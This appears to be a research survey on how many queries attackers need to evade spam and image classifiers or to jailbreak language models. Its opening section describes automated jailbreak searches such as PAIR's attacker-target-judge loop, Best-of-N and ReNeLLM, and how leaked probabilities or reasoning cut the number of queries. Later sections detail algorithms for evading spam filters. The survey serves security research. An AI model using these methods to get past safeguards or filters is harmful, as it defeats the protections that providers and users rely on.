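# How many queries it takes to evade a classifier or jailbreak a language model, 2005 to 2026

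## Queries, costs and what the attacker sees

A query attack tries to get past an automated filter or a language model's safeguards by trial and error. The attacker cannot look inside the target system, so they send it an input, observe the response, and keep changing the input until one gets through. Each input and its observed response make up one query. Since 2005, computer security researchers have measured a system's resistance by the number of queries an attack needs. They first applied this measure to spam filters, then to image classifiers, and now apply it to chatbots.

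### The spammer's test account

Suppose a webmail provider's filter blocks a spammer's advertisement. The spammer opens an account with the same provider and sends the advertisement there. If it lands in the junk folder, they remove a suspicious word or add a few innocent ones, and try again. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, uses this dummy account as its main example, and Lowd and Meek (2005) simulated it in *Adversarial Learning* with filters they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Evasion means changing a malicious input until the classifier passes it as innocent.

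The loop is much the same with a chatbot. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and some put separate filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a forbidden answer despite these defenses. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a program that automates the search for jailbreaks. A second language model, the attacker model, writes a prompt, and the target model answers it. A judge then decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The attacker model keeps the whole history of the exchange, while the target receives each prompt without that history.

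A spammer can tell whether an attack worked by checking which folder the message lands in. A chatbot may refuse, evade the question, lecture the user or give the harmful answer requested, and a person or program has to judge which it did. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the humans most often, in 88% of cases, but it also called 16% of the harmless responses jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier, mislabeled only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks rather than overcount them. The choice of judge affects the query count as well as the success rate, because the search uses more queries when the judge misses a real jailbreak and stops too soon when the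 judge accepts a worthless answer.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks, one of which translates requests into languages for which models have little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers for how specific and convincing they were. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between two judges does not by itself prove either one wrong. However, when they read 50 of the final answers from one target model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

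### What a response reveals

The spammer with the test account learns only whether each message was blocked or passed. Researchers call each such test a membership query, because the response shows only which of two classes the input belongs to. The response carries at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some systems return a number instead, such as a 93% probability that an image is pornographic. A chatbot returns a written answer, which may show what in the request led to a refusal and how close the model came to complying.

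A score helps an attacker because it shows progress that a verdict does not. Suppose a spammer adds the word "meeting" to an advertisement that the filter blocks by a wide margin. The filter still blocks it, and the spammer cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the word helped. If the filter also reported that its spam score had dropped from 93 to 90, the spammer would know to keep the word and roughly how much it helped. A linear filter, one of the simplest kinds, gives each feature of a message, such as a word, a fixed weight, adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold. Nelson and colleagues note that if the filter discloses the sum, an attacker can recover a filter with *D* features in *D* + 1 queries by solving a set of linear equations, so 1,001 queries are enough for 1,000 features.

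Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries it takes to fool an image classifier when the attacker sees less of its output. They changed pictures very slightly so that the classifier assigned each one to a wrong class chosen in advance. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 when the attacker saw only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million, more than 200 times the first figure, when the attacker saw only the name of the top class. The success rate was 99.2% with all the probabilities and 90% with only the name, although they tested the name-only version on just 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others.

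For language models, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) put the relation into a formula in *Bits Leaked per Query*. If each response carries *I* bits about what the attacker is trying to find out, and the attacker accepts a chance of failure *ε*, the attack needs at least log₂(1/*ε*) / *I* queries. For a 1% chance of failure, that means at least about 660 queries if each response leaks a hundredth of a bit, and 66 if it leaks a tenth. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models with jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack, which recover hidden instructions or deleted text, and stopped each attack at 2,000 queries. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Adding the probabilities that the model gave to its words reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

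The derivation treats an attack as learning one hidden fact from a series of clues. That fits recovering a hidden text better than it fits searching for a prompt that works, so the measured query counts probably deserve more weight than the formula.

Extra information helps only an attacker who uses it. The simplest attack in the same experiments paraphrased a request repeatedly, ignoring the replies, and it did no better when the model disclosed its probabilities. Even long replies may contain very little useful information. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads the target's replies to choose its next strategy. It jailbroke about 90% of requests on two Llama models but 38.5% and 16% on two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. He, Wen and colleagues suspect that the gpt-oss models word their refusals so uniformly that the program could learn nothing from them.

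### Five costs

An attacker pays for a successful input in several ways, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

The oldest kind of cost in the literature is modification cost, which is what the attacker loses by changing the message they wanted to send. An advertisement padded with a hundred innocent words sells less than the original, and one without the product's name may sell nothing. In 2005, Lowd and Meek posed the formal problem of how many queries an attacker needs to get this loss close to its minimum. Jailbreaks have a similar cost, since a model may answer a different question if the request is disguised too heavily.

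The second factor is the number of queries, which an attacker can increase to reduce the modification cost. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past one common type of filter. A spammer who guessed from public word lists, without sending any test messages, needed 112 words. A spammer who sent about 62,000 test messages could do it with 29. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, and 10,000 possibly too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

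Queries may also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. Language model providers generally charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates the cost of a query from the tokens it uses and the model's price.

A rate limit, which caps how many queries a user may send in a given period, can also slow an attack. At one query a second, the 11,550 queries of the median attack with full probabilities would take a little over three hours, and the 2.7 million queries with labels only would take a month.

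The fifth cost is the restriction or loss of accounts, since a flagged query can count against the account that sent it. A query is flagged when the system marks it as bad, even if the system is wrong, as when a filter mistakes a photograph of a puppy for something obscene. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that flagged queries cost an attacker far more than others because they can lead to throttling, suspension or a ban, and it proposes a formula that assigns each kind its own cost. In the attacks on image classifiers that the paper measured, at least half of all queries were flagged. For chatbots, He and colleagues cite documentation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saying that repeated hostile prompts may lead to warnings, restricted access or suspension.

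The following table compares four ways of attacking one spam filter. All the numbers are invented. The provider delivers at most 500 messages a day to the spammer's test account and closes a sending account after 50 flagged messages. Sending costs $1 per thousand messages, and the spammer in the last row also pays 10 cents per message to have a language model write it.

| Attack | Words added | Queries | Flagged queries | Money | Time | Accounts lost |
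|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without tests | 150 | 0 | 0 | $0 | none | 0 |
| Quick search | 40 | 2,000 | 1,500 | $2 | 4 days | 30 |
| Careful search | 40 | 20,000 | 200 | $20 | 40 days | 4 |
| Search with a language model | 40 | 300 | 250 | $30 | under 1 day | 5 |

Guessing uses no queries, accounts, time or money, but it produces a bloated message. The careful search uses the most queries of the four methods, yet a spammer who finds new accounts hard to get would prefer it to the quick search, which uses up 30 of them. The language model saves queries and time but costs the most money. Attackers can also use more of one resource to save another. Nelson and colleagues mention spammers who open several webmail accounts, and others who send slowly to avoid suspicion. In the example, a second test account would cut the careful search from 40 days to 20.

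### What a query count leaves out

The query count reported for an attack may cover only the attempts that worked, which can make a model look easier to jailbreak than it is. Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR up to 90 queries for each of 100 harmful requests. Successful runs averaged 23.7 queries for GPT-4 and 13.7 for Claude Instant 1.2, a small model from Anthropic, but PAIR succeeded on 48 requests with GPT-4 and only 3 with Claude. If each failed run used all 90 queries, PAIR used about 120 queries per jailbreak for GPT-4 and about 2,900 for Claude.

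*TRACE* (2026) routinely does this calculation, dividing the average effort over all runs by the success rate. He et al. also count a failed run as using its whole budget, but they average over all requests, successful or not. Lowd and Meek's query figures in *Adversarial Learning* exclude runs in which the search never started, which made up 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. The paper reports these exclusions, so readers can allow for them.

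*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the success rate counts a win on the first query the same as a win on the last one allowed. It proposes a mild discount for extra steps. With the setting used in the experiments, a success that exhausts the budget still earns at least 80% of full credit.

A count of queries to the target also omits the work an attacker does without contacting it. He and colleagues separately count attacker calls, meaning uses of the attacker model. In their tests on five models, the ReNeLLM attack averaged only 3.9 queries to the target per request, whereas Best-of-N sampling, which sends random variants of the request, averaged 42.5. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls, but ReNeLLM may rewrite a prompt up to ten times before it sends anything. Against GPT-5, with a limit of 20 queries to the target, ReNeLLM averaged 26 attacker calls per request. On these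 figures, an attacker who fears a ban would still choose ReNeLLM over Best-of-N, but one who is short of computing power might not.

Query counts need a definition of a single query. He et al. count refusals and blocked responses as queries, and when one request to the provider returns several independent answers, they count each answer.

"The number of queries" can mean a worst case, a mean or a median. Theorists usually prove bounds on the worst case, while experimenters tend to report a mean or a median. In one of Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, the median run took 261,000 queries and the longest almost 6.5 million. A few long runs like that can raise the mean considerably. The faster of the two attacks in their *Good Word Attacks* paper averaged between 3,000 and 4,300 queries, depending on the filter, but more than 60% of the time it found a hundred useful words in under 1,000.

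When a study counts each failed run as using the full query limit, the mean number of queries also depends on that limit. Against one of the five models that He and colleagues tested, the Rainbow Teaming attack averaged exactly 100 queries because every run failed and the limit was 100.

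## Reverse-engineering linear spam filters, 2004 to 2005

The practice of counting queries grew out of an earlier model in which the attacker already knew everything about the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter's designer know everything about each other. The spammer knows the weight the filter gives each word, and the designer knows what each change to a message costs the spammer and what a delivered message earns.

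A spammer with this knowledge doesn't need a test account. They calculate the cheapest set of changes that brings the message's score below the threshold, and make those changes if they cost less than delivery is worth. Finding the exact answer can be very slow when there are many words to choose from, but Dalvi and colleagues quickly found a close approximation by rounding the weights.

Dalvi and colleagues tried the attack on a collection of 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, which they designed to counter this attack, missed only 93. However, this defense required as much inside knowledge as the attack, since the designer had to know the spammer's costs.

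Dalvi and colleagues conceded that in practice neither side was likely to know the other's parameters, though they thought each could make a rough guess. They left incomplete information to future work. Lowd and Meek took it up a year later in *Adversarial Learning*. They called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked.

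### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek named their problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can test any other message with a membership query. They also know which message they would ideally send and how much they lose by changing it. If *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* in a message, *x*ᵢ* its value in the ideal message and *a*ᵢ the cost of changing it by one unit, the modification cost of the message is

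*a*(*x*) = *a*₁|*x*₁ − *x*₁*| + … + *a*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ*|

Deleting the product's name from an advertisement would have a high *a*ᵢ, and deleting an adjective a low one.

The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest modification cost of any message that the filter passes. A *k*-approximate solution is a message that passes with a cost of at most *k* times the MAC. For example, if a message needs at least 10 added words to pass, a 2-approximate solution adds no more than 20. A type of filter is "ACRE *k*-learnable" if some method always finds such a solution with a polynomial number of queries, meaning that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. That size includes the number of features and the number of digits needed to write the filter's weights.

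An ACRE attacker needs only one message, so despite the name, they do not have to reconstruct the filter. Work in learning theory usually studies how to build a copy that correctly labels most messages from a fixed distribution. For the ACRE attacker, all that matters is whether the one message passes and how well it serves the spammer. If every message served the spammer equally well, they could send the passing message they started with and make no queries.

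An attacker can also fail to reach this goal even when the filter is simple. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes only two messages. If the attacker starts with the one that is worse for their purposes, testing other messages gives no hint of where the better one is. They have to guess, and the number of possibilities doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Linear filters don't have this problem, because each feature pushes the score in the same direction in every message.

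### Measuring the weights one at a time

Lowd and Meek first solved the problem for linear filters with continuous features, meaning features that can take any numerical value. An invented filter with three features shows how the method works. The features are links, capitalized words and exclamation marks, each counted per hundred words so that fractions are possible. The filter computes

score = 4 × links + 1 × capitalized words + 2 × exclamation marks

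and blocks any message that scores above 48. The spammer does not know the weights or the threshold. Their ideal message has 5 links, 24 capitalized words and 12 exclamation marks, so it scores 68. Removing a link costs them 8, because links bring in customers, while removing a capitalized word or an exclamation mark costs 1. They also have a newsletter that passes, with 1 link, 4 capitalized words and no exclamation marks.

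The spammer begins by turning the blocked message into the newsletter one feature at a time, testing it after each change. Cutting the links from 5 to 1 leaves the message blocked. Cutting the exclamation marks from 12 to 0 gets it through, so the filter must give weight to exclamation marks. This step took two queries, and in general it takes at most one per feature.

Next, the spammer uses binary search to find the boundary between blocked and passed messages. They test a value halfway between a blocked one and a passed one, keep the half in which the verdict changes, and repeat. With 1 link and 24 capitalized words, the boundary is at 10 exclamation marks. After six queries, the spammer knows it is between 9.94 and 10.13.

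The spammer then removes one more exclamation mark, leaving 8.94. This puts the message below the threshold by about the weight of one exclamation mark, and the spammer uses that gap to measure the other features. Five queries show that it takes between 0.50 and 0.56 of a link to get the message blocked, so one link weighs about 1.9 times as much as an exclamation mark, close to the true ratio of 2. Six more queries show that it takes between 2 and 2.25 capitalized words to close the gap, so each weighs a little under half as much as an exclamation mark. The full algorithm also tries a very large change to each feature first, to rule out features with no weight, but the count here excludes those tests.

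The last step is to choose which feature to change. Links have the largest weight, but at a cost of 8 each they reduce the score least per unit of cost. Exclamation marks reduce it most. The spammer should change only exclamation marks, because the score and the cost are both simple sums. Each exclamation mark removed lowers the score by the same amount and costs the same, so switching to another feature partway would only raise the total cost. Starting again from the ideal message, the spammer uses six queries to find that it passes with 1.88 exclamation marks. The modification cost is about 10.1, compared with a MAC of 10.

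The attack took 25 queries. If the filter had returned its scores, four would have been enough. When it returns only verdicts, each feature takes a handful of queries, and halving the error takes about one more per feature. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get an attacker as close to the MAC as they like with a polynomial number of queries. The proof assumes that a feature can change without limit, but a spammer may run out of exclamation marks to remove and have to move on to the next-best feature.

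### Words that are either present or absent

The method fails on the many spam filters that record only whether each word appears in a message. A spammer can't change a message by less than a whole word, so they may be unable to bring it close enough to the boundary to measure a small weight.

Even finding out whether a word matters can be very hard. A word matters only if adding or removing it changes the verdict on some message. Suppose a filter blocks any score above 16 and gives five words the weights 3, 5, 8, 13 and 0.5. The fifth word matters because a message containing the words weighted 3 and 13 scores exactly 16 and passes, but adding the fifth word gets it blocked. If the threshold were 15, the fifth word would never matter, because no combination of the other four weights adds up to 15.

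To find out whether the fifth word matters, we therefore have to check whether some of the other weights add up exactly to the threshold. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no one knows a method that finds the answer in polynomial time in every case. Four words have only 16 combinations, but 40 have more than a trillion. Lowd and Meek used this connection to prove that deciding whether a given word matters is also NP-complete.

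They avoided the difficulty by not trying to learn the weights. Their algorithm for Boolean features, which are either present or absent, starts from the message that passes and lists every way it differs from the ideal advertisement. It then tries to shorten the list by undoing one change or replacing two changes with one new change, and keeps the result if the message still passes. It stops when neither step works.

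The result never has more than twice as many changes as necessary. Suppose three changes could lower the advertisement's score by the 12 points needed. At least one of the three must lower it by 4 or more. Suppose also that the algorithm has a message with seven changes. It can't undo any of them without the filter blocking the message, so any six of them together lower the score by less than 12. If those six are split into three pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than 4. The algorithm could replace that pair with the single change worth 4 or more, so it wouldn't have stopped at seven. The full proof also covers the case in which the two messages share some of their changes.

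This guarantee holds only if every change counts as equally bad, so it treats deleting the product's name as no worse than adding the word "meeting". The number of queries is polynomial but may still be huge. A message with 100 changes has 4,950 pairs to replace, and trying each of 23,000 dictionary words in place of each pair would take more than 100 million queries. For their experiment, Lowd and Meek made the algorithm remember changes that had already failed and divided the changes into fixed pairs instead of trying every combination, which leaves 50 pairs in this example. The guarantee still holds because at least one of the fixed pairs must be average or worse.

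### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested this version on two filters trained on the 500,000 Hotmail messages. Each filter used almost 290,000 features, such as the presence of particular words. One was a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight separately according to how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together to fit the training messages. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. That rate would be far too high for a real service, but they attributed some of it to volunteers labeling their mail inconsistently.

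The simulated spammer did not know the filter's full set of features and worked from one of three lists of English words: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common in the training messages, or 1,000 chosen at random. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, trying to disguise the same spam message each time.

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
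|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the median message was at most 17% above the MAC, and no run ended more than 50% above it, although the theoretical bound was 100%. The shorter word lists were a worthwhile trade-off for the spammer. Against the naive Bayes filter, using the 1,000 common words instead of the dictionary required changing 11 more words but saved more than 230,000 queries.

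The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter but easier to evade. In *Good Word Attacks*, which used the same Hotmail data, Lowd and Meek found that it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate mail. It also relied more heavily on a few words. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail could supply 63% of the change in score needed to get a typical blocked message through the maximum entropy filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Evading a filter that gives a few words so much weight takes fewer changes, so the algorithm also has fewer changes to test. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, their good word attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

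The table leaves out runs that failed at the start, which were more common against the maximum entropy filter, at 27.6%. In those runs, the simulated spammer changed the words in the message body one by one, but the verdict never changed because other features, such as those in the header, decided it. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get past this by adjusting the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. That seems reasonable, since finding out that a pair is useless takes at most one query for each word that differs. Still, if those runs count as failures, the median over all the maximum entropy runs is at about the 69th percentile of the successful ones, so the typical attack took more queries than the table suggests.

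### A shorter search for good words

Lowd and Meek designed these algorithms to be easy to analyze and expected that a spammer who knew something about email could manage with far fewer queries. *Good Word Attacks* supports this, although the spammer in that paper wants a list of innocent words that will help many different messages through, rather than the smallest change that will get a particular message through.

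The simpler of its two attacks starts with a message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer adds dictionary words to it one at a time, using one query per word, and lists those that get the message through until the list is long enough. This took a few thousand queries on average. Adding 59 of the listed words would get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 20 would do the same against the maximum entropy filter.

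The second attack also ranks the words by testing how well each one offsets words that the filter associates with spam. Ranking cut the lists to 29 and 9 words but took more than 60,000 queries against each filter. A spammer who can tolerate a somewhat longer message would do much better with the simpler attack.

Spammers can use public text to choose words without querying the filter. Lowd and Meek compared word frequencies in a public archive of spam with those in news articles, ordinary English and old internet discussion groups. A spammer needed 112 words to evade naive Bayes when choosing words that were common in Reuters news stories and rare in spam. Choosing common words without comparing them with spam took about 900 words at best. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already adding them. Lowd and Meek suggested using queries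 to test only the words that stand out in the public frequency comparison, but they did not measure how many queries this would save.

### What "polynomial" tells a defender

If the number of queries doubled with each new feature, a filter with a few hundred features would be beyond any spammer's reach. Lowd and Meek proved with their polynomial bound that linear filters don't have this protection. A defender can't predict from the bound how many test messages an attack will take, however, because linear and quadratic growth are both polynomial. For a list of 23,000 words, the first could mean 23,000 queries and the second 529 million. In the experiment, the dictionary was 23 times as long as the shorter lists, but the median attack needed only 10 to 13 times as many queries.

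The bound also gives only the maximum number of queries an attacker needs, while a defender would like to know the minimum. The median of 119,000 queries against the maximum entropy filter is the number one algorithm used. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang, 2010) later gave a method that needs fewer queries for linear filters. Lowd and Meek ended by asking which filters are provably hard to evade.

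On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable because a spammer can run many tests in parallel. The extra mail would have been negligible for large spam operations of the following years. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and estimated in *On the Spam Campaign Trail* that one of its campaigns reached about 400 million addresses in three weeks. For a campaign of that size, 100,000 test messages would add 0.025% to the mail sent. Each hijacked computer sent an average of 152 messages a minute, so a single one could have sent all the tests in about 11 hours. Finding out whether the filter had blocked each message would have been harder, because that requires access to an account behind the filter.

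Spammers seem to have used far fewer tests than this. Kreibich and colleagues found a Storm template that went to just four addresses at large email providers, followed a few hours later by a revised version sent to the same four. They suspected that the operator was checking the message against the providers' filters. The operators of another network, Cutwail, did much of their testing without contacting the target. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, reports that Cutwail's control servers ran their own copies of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, and that customers could adjust a message there until it passed. Neither operation was looking for the smallest change that would get a message through, so these cases are weak evidence of how many queries that would take. They suggest, however, that a defender who watches only for accounts receiving 100,000 test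 messages would miss the tests that spammers ran.

A defender can also make the attacker's knowledge go out of date. Lowd and Meek considered having the filter give inconsistent verdicts, but rejected this as a general defense because an attacker can repeat each test and take the majority verdict. If a filter were wrong at random 10% of the time, testing each message three times would cut the attacker's error to about 3%, while users would still get the wrong verdict 10% of the time.

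Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defense. Under the longer good word attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After they retrained the filters on examples of the disguised spam, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. A spammer facing a regularly retrained filter has to find a new word list each time the old one stops working. However, the test favored the defender, because the retrained filters had seen thousands of messages disguised with words from the same list that the spammer kept using. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a provider could retrain its filter faster than spammers could find new words.

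## Evasion without learning the decision boundary, 2010 to 2012

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features measures the weights of a linear filter and then uses them to choose the smallest change that gets a message through. This is practical because a linear filter has only one weight per feature. Many other filters have boundaries far too intricate to map with queries, but Nelson and colleagues proved in 2010 that an attacker can evade a large family of filters without mapping the boundary. The attacker finds a message that passes with close to the smallest possible change and learns very little else about the filter.

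A longer paper from the same year, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), covers more ways of measuring modification cost. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012). The researchers dropped the name ACRE because their attacker no longer reverse-engineers the filter, and called the problem near-optimal evasion. The attacker tries to find an input that passes the filter and has a modification cost within a factor of (1 + *ε*) of the MAC, so *ε* = 0.1 allows a cost 10% above the minimum. The attacker starts with the blocked input they would ideally send and any one input that passes.

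### Filters with a convex region

We can treat each input as a point in a space with one axis per feature. A filter divides this space into a region it blocks and a region it passes. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as with a ball but not a ring. Nelson and colleagues call a filter convex-inducing if at least one of its two regions is convex.

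A linear filter has a flat boundary, and the region on each side is a half-space, which is convex. A network monitor might instead summarize normal traffic as an average point and raise an alarm about anything more than a fixed distance away. It passes everything inside a ball and blocks everything outside, so only the passed region is convex.

The blocked region can also be the convex one. Some filters block a message only if it breaks several linear rules at once, so the blocked region is the intersection of several half-spaces. Each rule can add a flat face to the region's boundary.

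Mapping such a region can take an extremely large number of queries. Goyal and Rademacher (2009) proved in *Learning convex bodies is hard* that some convex regions with *d* features take at least 2^(*c*√(*d*/*δ*)) queries to copy, where *δ* is the share of the volume that the copy may get wrong and *c* is a constant. For a fixed accuracy, quadrupling the number of features squares this bound. The bound holds even if the learner also receives random points from inside the region.

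Goyal and Rademacher's proof starts with an octahedron, which has six corners and eight faces. A low pyramid can be added to any face and the shape stays convex. In *n* dimensions, the corresponding shape has 2*n* corners and 2ⁿ faces, and each face may or may not have a pyramid. A query inside one of the possible pyramids shows only whether that pyramid is there. With 20 features, there are more than a million faces to check. They then combine several of these shapes so that a copy with the wrong pyramids is wrong about most of the volume.

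*Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) later showed that even a very poor copy can be impossible to learn with a polynomial number of membership queries. For convex regions that are symmetric about a center, no method limited to that many queries can do much better than random guessing at telling which points are inside. The possible advantage over guessing shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of features.

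An attacker who wants one good message can ignore almost all of this detail. Suppose the blocked region is one of Goyal and Rademacher's octahedra, the ideal message is at its center, and changes to every feature count equally. Leaving through a corner then requires the least total change, no matter which faces have pyramids. With 20 features, the attacker has 40 corners to consider instead of about a million faces.

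### Testing the corners of a cost ball

Nelson and colleagues turned this idea into a search that works for any convex blocked region, provided that modification cost is the weighted sum Lowd and Meek used, known as an L1 cost. The inputs with cost at most *C* form a cost ball. With two features, the ball is a diamond centered on the ideal message, and with three it is an octahedron. With *D* features it has 2*D* corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single feature until the cost equals *C*.

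If the blocked region is convex and contains every corner of the ball, it contains the whole ball, because every input in the ball is a weighted average of the corners. For example, suppose every change costs 1 and the filter blocks the ideal message both with 10 capitalized words removed and with 10 exclamation marks removed. The ideal message with 4 capitalized words and 6 exclamation marks removed lies on the straight line between those two, so the filter must block it too.

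So 2*D* queries are enough to show whether the MAC is above *C*. If the filter blocks every corner, nothing that costs *C* or less can pass, and the attacker repeats the test with a larger ball. If the filter passes a corner, the attacker has a message that costs *C* and repeats the test with a smaller ball. Nelson and colleagues call this multi-line search, because it searches along 2*D* lines that start from the ideal message.

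An invented filter with two features shows the steps. It counts capitalized words and exclamation marks per hundred words, and blocks a message only if both of these conditions hold:

capitalized words > 25

capitalized words + 2 × exclamation marks > 76

The spammer's ideal message has 40 capitalized words and 30 exclamation marks, and adding or removing one of either costs 1. They have a message that passes, with 20 capitalized words and 10 exclamation marks, so its cost is 40. Suppose they also know that every message costing less than 2.5 is blocked. They want to find a message that passes and costs at most 10% more than the MAC.

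| Round | Cost tested | Blocked | Passed | Range left for the MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | All four corners | None | 10 to 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 more capitalized words | 20 fewer capitalized words | 10 to 20 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 14.1 fewer capitalized words, 14.1 more exclamation marks | 14.1 fewer exclamation marks | 10 to 14.1 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 11.9 fewer exclamation marks | None | 11.9 to 14.1 |
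| 5 | 13.0 | None | 13.0 fewer exclamation marks | 11.9 to 13.0 |

The search takes 11 queries because the spammer skips some of the corners. They end a round as soon as one message passes, since a single pass proves that the MAC is no higher than the cost tested. They also drop every direction that was blocked in that round. For instance, they stop adding capitalized words after round 2. The ideal message and the one with 20 more capitalized words are both blocked, so everything between them is blocked too, and adding more than 20 would cost more than a message that has already passed.

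The final message has a cost of about 13, compared with a MAC of 12. The spammer still does not know that the filter has two rules, because a single weighted sum of the two features could have produced the same 11 verdicts.

### How many rounds the search needs

Each round tests the geometric mean of the highest cost known to be too low and the lowest cost known to be enough. In round 1 above, that is the square root of 2.5 × 40, or 10. The search uses the geometric mean because the attacker wants to get within a percentage of the MAC, which depends on the ratio between the two costs. Each round replaces this ratio with its square root, whatever the result.

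If *G* is the starting ratio, the number of rounds is

*L* = ⌈log₂(log₂ *G* / log₂(1 + *ε*))⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a filter with 1,000 features, a starting ratio of 1,024 and *ε* = 0.1. The logarithm of 1,024 is 10 and the logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.1375. Dividing the first by the second gives about 73, whose logarithm is 6.2, so *L* = 7. The ratio falls from 1,024 to 32 in the first round, then to 5.7, 2.4, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and finally 1.06.

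Each round tests at most 2,000 corners, so the attack takes at most 14,000 queries. In general the bound is 2*DL*, or O(*L*·*D*) without constant factors. The starting information hardly affects this bound. Raising the ratio from 1,024 to about a million would add only one round.

This bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Nelson and colleagues weakened that dependence with a K-step version, which performs several steps of the binary search along one direction and then tests all the others in a single sweep, at the highest cost that was blocked. If the others are all blocked too, that sweep confirms the progress from all of those steps. If one of them passes, the attacker can drop at least the direction they started with. Taking more steps between sweeps reduces the number of sweeps, but it wastes more queries each time another direction turns out to be better. The best compromise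 is about √*L* steps, which gives a bound of O(*L* + √*L*·*D*).

With constants included, the bound is *L* + 2*D*(2⌈√*L*⌉ + 1). The table compares the two methods for 1,000 features and a starting ratio of 1,024.

| Accuracy wanted | Rounds (*L*) | Most queries, multi-line search | Most queries, K-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the MAC | 7 | 14,000 | 14,007 |
| Within 1% | 10 | 20,000 | 18,010 |
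| Within 0.1% | 13 | 26,000 | 18,013 |
| Within 0.01% | 17 | 34,000 | 22,017 |

At 10% accuracy the K-step guarantee is no better. It is much better only at levels of precision that few spammers would care about, because *L* is the logarithm of a logarithm and rarely gets large. Both columns show worst-case guarantees, so either method may need far fewer queries against a particular filter.

Linear filters take even fewer queries to evade, because the attacker can tell from the message that passes which way to change each feature. If that message has fewer exclamation marks than the ideal message, for example, the attacker doesn't need to test adding any. This removes up to half the directions and lowers the limit in the main example from 14,000 queries to 7,000.

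The search also works when the attacker starts without a message that passes. They can test balls with costs of 2, 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 times a cost they know to be too low, until one of the corners passes. An attacker who cannot change a certain feature, such as the web address that an advertisement exists to promote, leaves it out of the search. The guarantee no longer holds if some features cost nothing to change, because a message that passes at no cost could be any distance away along them.

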